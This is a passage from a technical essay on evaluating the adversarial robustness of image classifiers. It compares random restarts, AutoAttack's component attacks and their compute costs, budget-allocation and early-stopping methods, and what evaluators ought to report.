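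The rule can fail because the setting that is best for one run may not be best for many. Suppose one setting fools the model on the same half of the images in every run, while another has a 30% chance per run on 80% of the images. After one run, the first has fooled the model on 50% of the images and the second on 24%. After ten runs, the first is still at 50% and the second has reached 78%. ODI behaves a little like the second setting, since a single ODI run can do worse than a run from a uniform start. An evaluator who tunes with one restart might therefore reject it. Rerunning the best two or three settings with ten restarts each, on a few hundred images, would catch most such mistakes with little extra computation.

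### AutoAttack's answer

AutoAttack hardly uses restarts, and its settings are fixed, so evaluators don't have to choose between steps and restarts or tune anything else. Croce and Hein set 100 steps for every white-box run. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy runs once, the targeted versions of Auto-PGD and FAB run once for each of nine wrong classes, and the Square Attack runs once with 5,000 queries. (The paper's introduction mentions five restarts for each white-box attack, but the section that defines AutoAttack specifies single runs.)

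Croce and Hein rely on the differences between the four attacks, since any one of them can fail badly on some model. They compared each attack with the best one on the same model. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square, 59 for FAB and just under 12 for targeted Auto-PGD. The 89-point gap came from a network that had 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under targeted Auto-PGD. More runs of the cross-entropy attack would probably have done little on that network.

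AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported on 48 of 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. The difference was more than 10 percentage points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight.

On the remaining model, the defence's developers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps and reported 52.81% robust accuracy. AutoAttack gave 52.84%, a difference of three images in 10,000. The developers' attack used 36,000 gradient evaluations on every image it failed to fool, while AutoAttack used 1,900, plus 5,000 forward passes, which take less computation. AutoAttack's nine targeted Auto-PGD runs alone gave 52.85%.

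The 180 random runs were probably targeted too, so this doesn't quite show that nine targeted runs can replace them. 180 is 20 runs for each of nine wrong classes, an arrangement Gowal and colleagues used in the same year, and three of the defence's developers worked on both papers. If so, 20 random starts per class did no better than one run per class with a better step schedule, combined with three other attacks. The model may also be one where extra starts help little, because its training encouraged it to be nearly linear around each image, and the start matters least on such a model once the target is fixed.

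### What each part of AutoAttack costs

In their ablation, Melis and colleagues measured how much computation each stage takes. They also switched random starts on and off, with little effect. The table shows the ℓ∞ results without random starts for an ordinary robust model and for the model with masked gradients. Each row adds an attack to the ones above it.

| Attacks run | Ordinary model: queries per image | Seconds for 1,000 images | Attack success | Masked model: queries per image | Seconds for 1,000 images |
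|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD | 196 | 74 | 28.6% | 142 | 22 |
| + targeted Auto-PGD | 1,440 | 556 | 32.2% | 629 | 193 |
| + FAB | 3,290 | 1,258 | 32.2% | 1,267 | 359 |
| + Square | 6,683 | 2,449 | 32.2% | 1,818 | 672 |

On the ordinary model, the last two attacks, FAB and Square, took 78% of the queries and fooled it on no further images. Results were similar on the other two ordinary models and under ℓ2, where the two attacks together never added more than 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000. Melis and colleagues conclude that the extra compute is not worthwhile for models without masked gradients.

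Square is hard to leave out because an evaluator may not know whether a model has masked gradients until Square has run. On the masked model, Square raised the success rate by 10.9 points. FAB is easier to leave out, since it added nothing there either.

A small test with Square would settle many such cases. On the masked model, 244 of the 1,000 images withstood the first three attacks, and Square then succeeded on 109 of them, or 45%. If the evaluator had tried Square on only 20 of the 244, the chance of seeing no success would have been less than one in 100,000. Testing 20 images would take at most 100,000 forward passes, compared with about 3.4 million for running Square on the ordinary model's surviving images. Milder cases need a larger sample. On Mądry's MNIST network, the full AutoAttack succeeded on only about 2% of the images that had withstood Auto-PGD, so an evaluator would need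 about 130 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

No fixed set of attacks is enough for every defence, whatever the budget. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to design attacks specific to them. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. More recently, the noisy multi-scale defence discussed earlier looked about fifty points more robust under AutoAttack than under an adapted attack. For an unusual defence, a day working out why the gradient fails is likely to be more useful than a week of restarts.

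### Letting an algorithm divide the budget

Scionis and colleagues let an algorithm choose how to spend a budget. They started with seven attacks that look for the smallest successful change. Each attack could make an ordinary run and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, and five of the seven could also restart from random points. Each run was limited to 1,000 queries (500 steps).

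Scionis and colleagues scored a set of attacks by plotting robust accuracy against the size of the permitted change and comparing that curve with the *attack frontier*, the curve obtained by taking the best result for each image from the whole pool of attacks. The idea of scoring attacks against a frontier comes from AttackBench, a benchmark that, as they describe it, gives every attack the same query budget and ranks the attacks individually. Their algorithm instead builds a combination of attacks. It starts with none and repeatedly adds a new run or lengthens one already chosen, whichever improves the average score most per query, until the query budget is used up.

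The table breaks down the 12,000 queries used per image. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values the attacker changes, regardless of how large the changes are.

| Norm | Ordinary runs | Random restarts | Runs aimed at one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

Restarts took 73% of the ℓ∞ budget. At 4,000 queries their share was only 45%, so the algorithm chose ordinary runs first and moved on to restarts once those runs offered little further improvement. It also stopped lengthening the ordinary Auto-PGD runs at 350 steps (700 queries), although it could have gone to 500 steps. This supports lengthening runs before adding restarts, as suggested above.

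The near absence of targeted runs under ℓ∞ is surprising, because the comparison by Croce and Hein strongly favoured them. The reason may be that Scionis and colleagues optimize the whole curve, including very small and very large changes, and their attacks shrink the permitted change during the run. Results at the usual ℓ∞ limit suggest that using so few targeted runs weakens the combination. On 13 models that the algorithm had not seen, the 12,000-query combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on only five, and its robust accuracy was 0.2 points higher on average. AutoAttack used at most 6,691 queries on those models. Under ℓ2, where targeted runs took the largest share, the combination did at least as well on all 13, and its robust accuracy was 1.5 points lower on average.

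A larger budget also helped little under ℓ∞. Going from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the average score from 99.29% to 99.57% of the frontier, while under ℓ1 it rose from 97.83% to 98.94%. The frontier is only the best result from one pool of attacks, all of which use gradients. A defence that masks gradients would therefore look strong at any budget, and Scionis and colleagues say that their method does not evaluate such defences faithfully.

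### Stronger single runs and larger test sets

Improving the attack can reduce computation more than dividing the budget better. Xie and colleagues report that one 100-step run of their attack takes about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. On the 29 models they tested, its robust accuracy was at most 0.37 points above AutoAttack's. Adding nine targeted runs of Auto-PGD raised the time to about 25% of AutoAttack's and gave a robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack's on all 29 models.

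They also measured how much each additional attack helps by starting with their own attack and adding 16 others one at a time on ten CIFAR-10 models. On nine of the models, all 16 together lowered robust accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.28 points, and most of that came from the first few additions. On the tenth, the drop was 1.36 points, and attacks were still finding new errors late in the sequence. An evaluator can reasonably stop if the first two or three additions change almost nothing, but should keep going if they lower robust accuracy by several tenths of a point.

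Xie and colleagues used the saving to attack far more images. They took a set of captioned web images, removed broken links, icons and statistical outliers, and kept a million photographs. The photographs have no ImageNet labels, so they counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's original prediction. They estimated that AutoAttack would need several months for the full set, so they ran it on a random 10,000 instead. For one transformer model, AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds (more than six hours) and their attack took 718 seconds.

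The choice of images mattered far more than the choice of attack. One ImageNet model kept its prediction on 16.3% of the web images under AutoAttack and on 20.66% under ordinary PGD. On the standard ImageNet test images, it kept 57.26% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is about 73% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The difference is probably partly because many web photographs show none of the ImageNet classes, so the model's original prediction is a weak guess that a small change can overturn. Even so, the difference between the image sets is far larger than the few tenths of a point that extra restarts make.

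### Giving up early

Surviving images take most of the compute, so an evaluator can save much more by giving up on some of them. The attack by Liu and colleagues does this with the discarding rule described above. It attacks 55% of the images on average over the first ten runs, and the share later falls to 3%.

On a CIFAR-10 model with 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, Liu's attack used 4.5 million forward and 2.2 million backward passes for the whole test set, compared with AutoAttack's 51.2 million and 12.9 million. It still brought accuracy 0.10 points lower. The reduction in passes was much smaller on all four models where ODI had done far worse than AutoAttack. On the feature scattering network, for example, Liu's attack used 5.4 million backward passes, compared with AutoAttack's 8.2 million.

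Giving up early on an image also requires a budget large enough for several runs. When Xie and colleagues limited every attack to 100 steps per image, Liu's attack left robust accuracy 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than their own attack did on five of seven CIFAR-10 models. (The other two rows have identical entries for Liu's attack, which looks like a copying error.) With so few steps, the early loss is only a rough guide to which images are worth pursuing, and the attack has no later runs in which to use the steps it saved.

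To check how much a dropping rule misses, the evaluator can pick 200 dropped images at random after the attack finishes and give each the full budget. If none of them yields an error, then with 95% confidence the full budget would find errors on fewer than 1.5% of the dropped images.

Scionis and colleagues apply the same idea to whole defences. Their 4,000-query attack is the first 4,000 queries of their 12,000-query attack, and further queries can only lower a model's curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries already lies entirely below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new one using a third of the queries. In their example, a model trained against three norms at once fell below one trained only against ℓ∞ at every size of change. The same reasoning works with restarts and a single limit. If the new defence is at 48% after one run and the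 old one was at 52% after 20, the other 19 runs are unnecessary. The old defence's score is only an upper bound, so the decision is safe only if that defence's true robustness is close to its measured score.

### What to report

Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluating adversarial robustness in 2019. They advise evaluators to start the search at a random offset, try different step sizes, and verify that doubling the number of iterations does not raise the success rate. They also recommend plotting the attack's effectiveness against the number of iterations and describing every setting. As a separate test, they suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image and checking that these succeed less often than the white-box attack.

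It also specifies how to combine attacks. Let $f(a(x))$ be 1 if the model is right on the image that attack $a$ makes from $x$, and 0 otherwise. The figure to report is

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \min_{a}\; f(a(x)),$$

with the minimum taken separately for each image. For restarts, each run is one of the attacks $a$, and the formula is the usual rule that an image counts as fooled if any run succeeds.

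Carlini and colleagues stress that the list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that following it without thought would probably do harm. For restarts in particular, a reader needs a few facts to judge or repeat a result:

- The number of steps per run and the number of runs, with the first run included. Scionis and colleagues allow five restarts in addition to the first run, which makes six runs, while other papers would call six runs "six restarts".
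- The distribution of the starting points. A uniform start, the original image and an ODI start can give different results with the same number of runs, and for ODI the number and size of the initial steps matter too.
- The number of test images and how the evaluator chose them.
- The rule for success, including whether intermediate steps count and what happened to images that the evaluator stopped attacking.
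- The restart curve, preferably for two kinds of start.

Plotting robust accuracy against the number of runs takes no extra compute if the evaluator records which run first succeeded on each image. Anyone can then calculate robust accuracy after any smaller number of runs and compare it with the result in a paper that used fewer.

The checklist also includes releasing the code and the trained model, which saves evaluators' time rather than computation. When Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences in 2018, they spent five times as long reimplementing the defences as attacking them.
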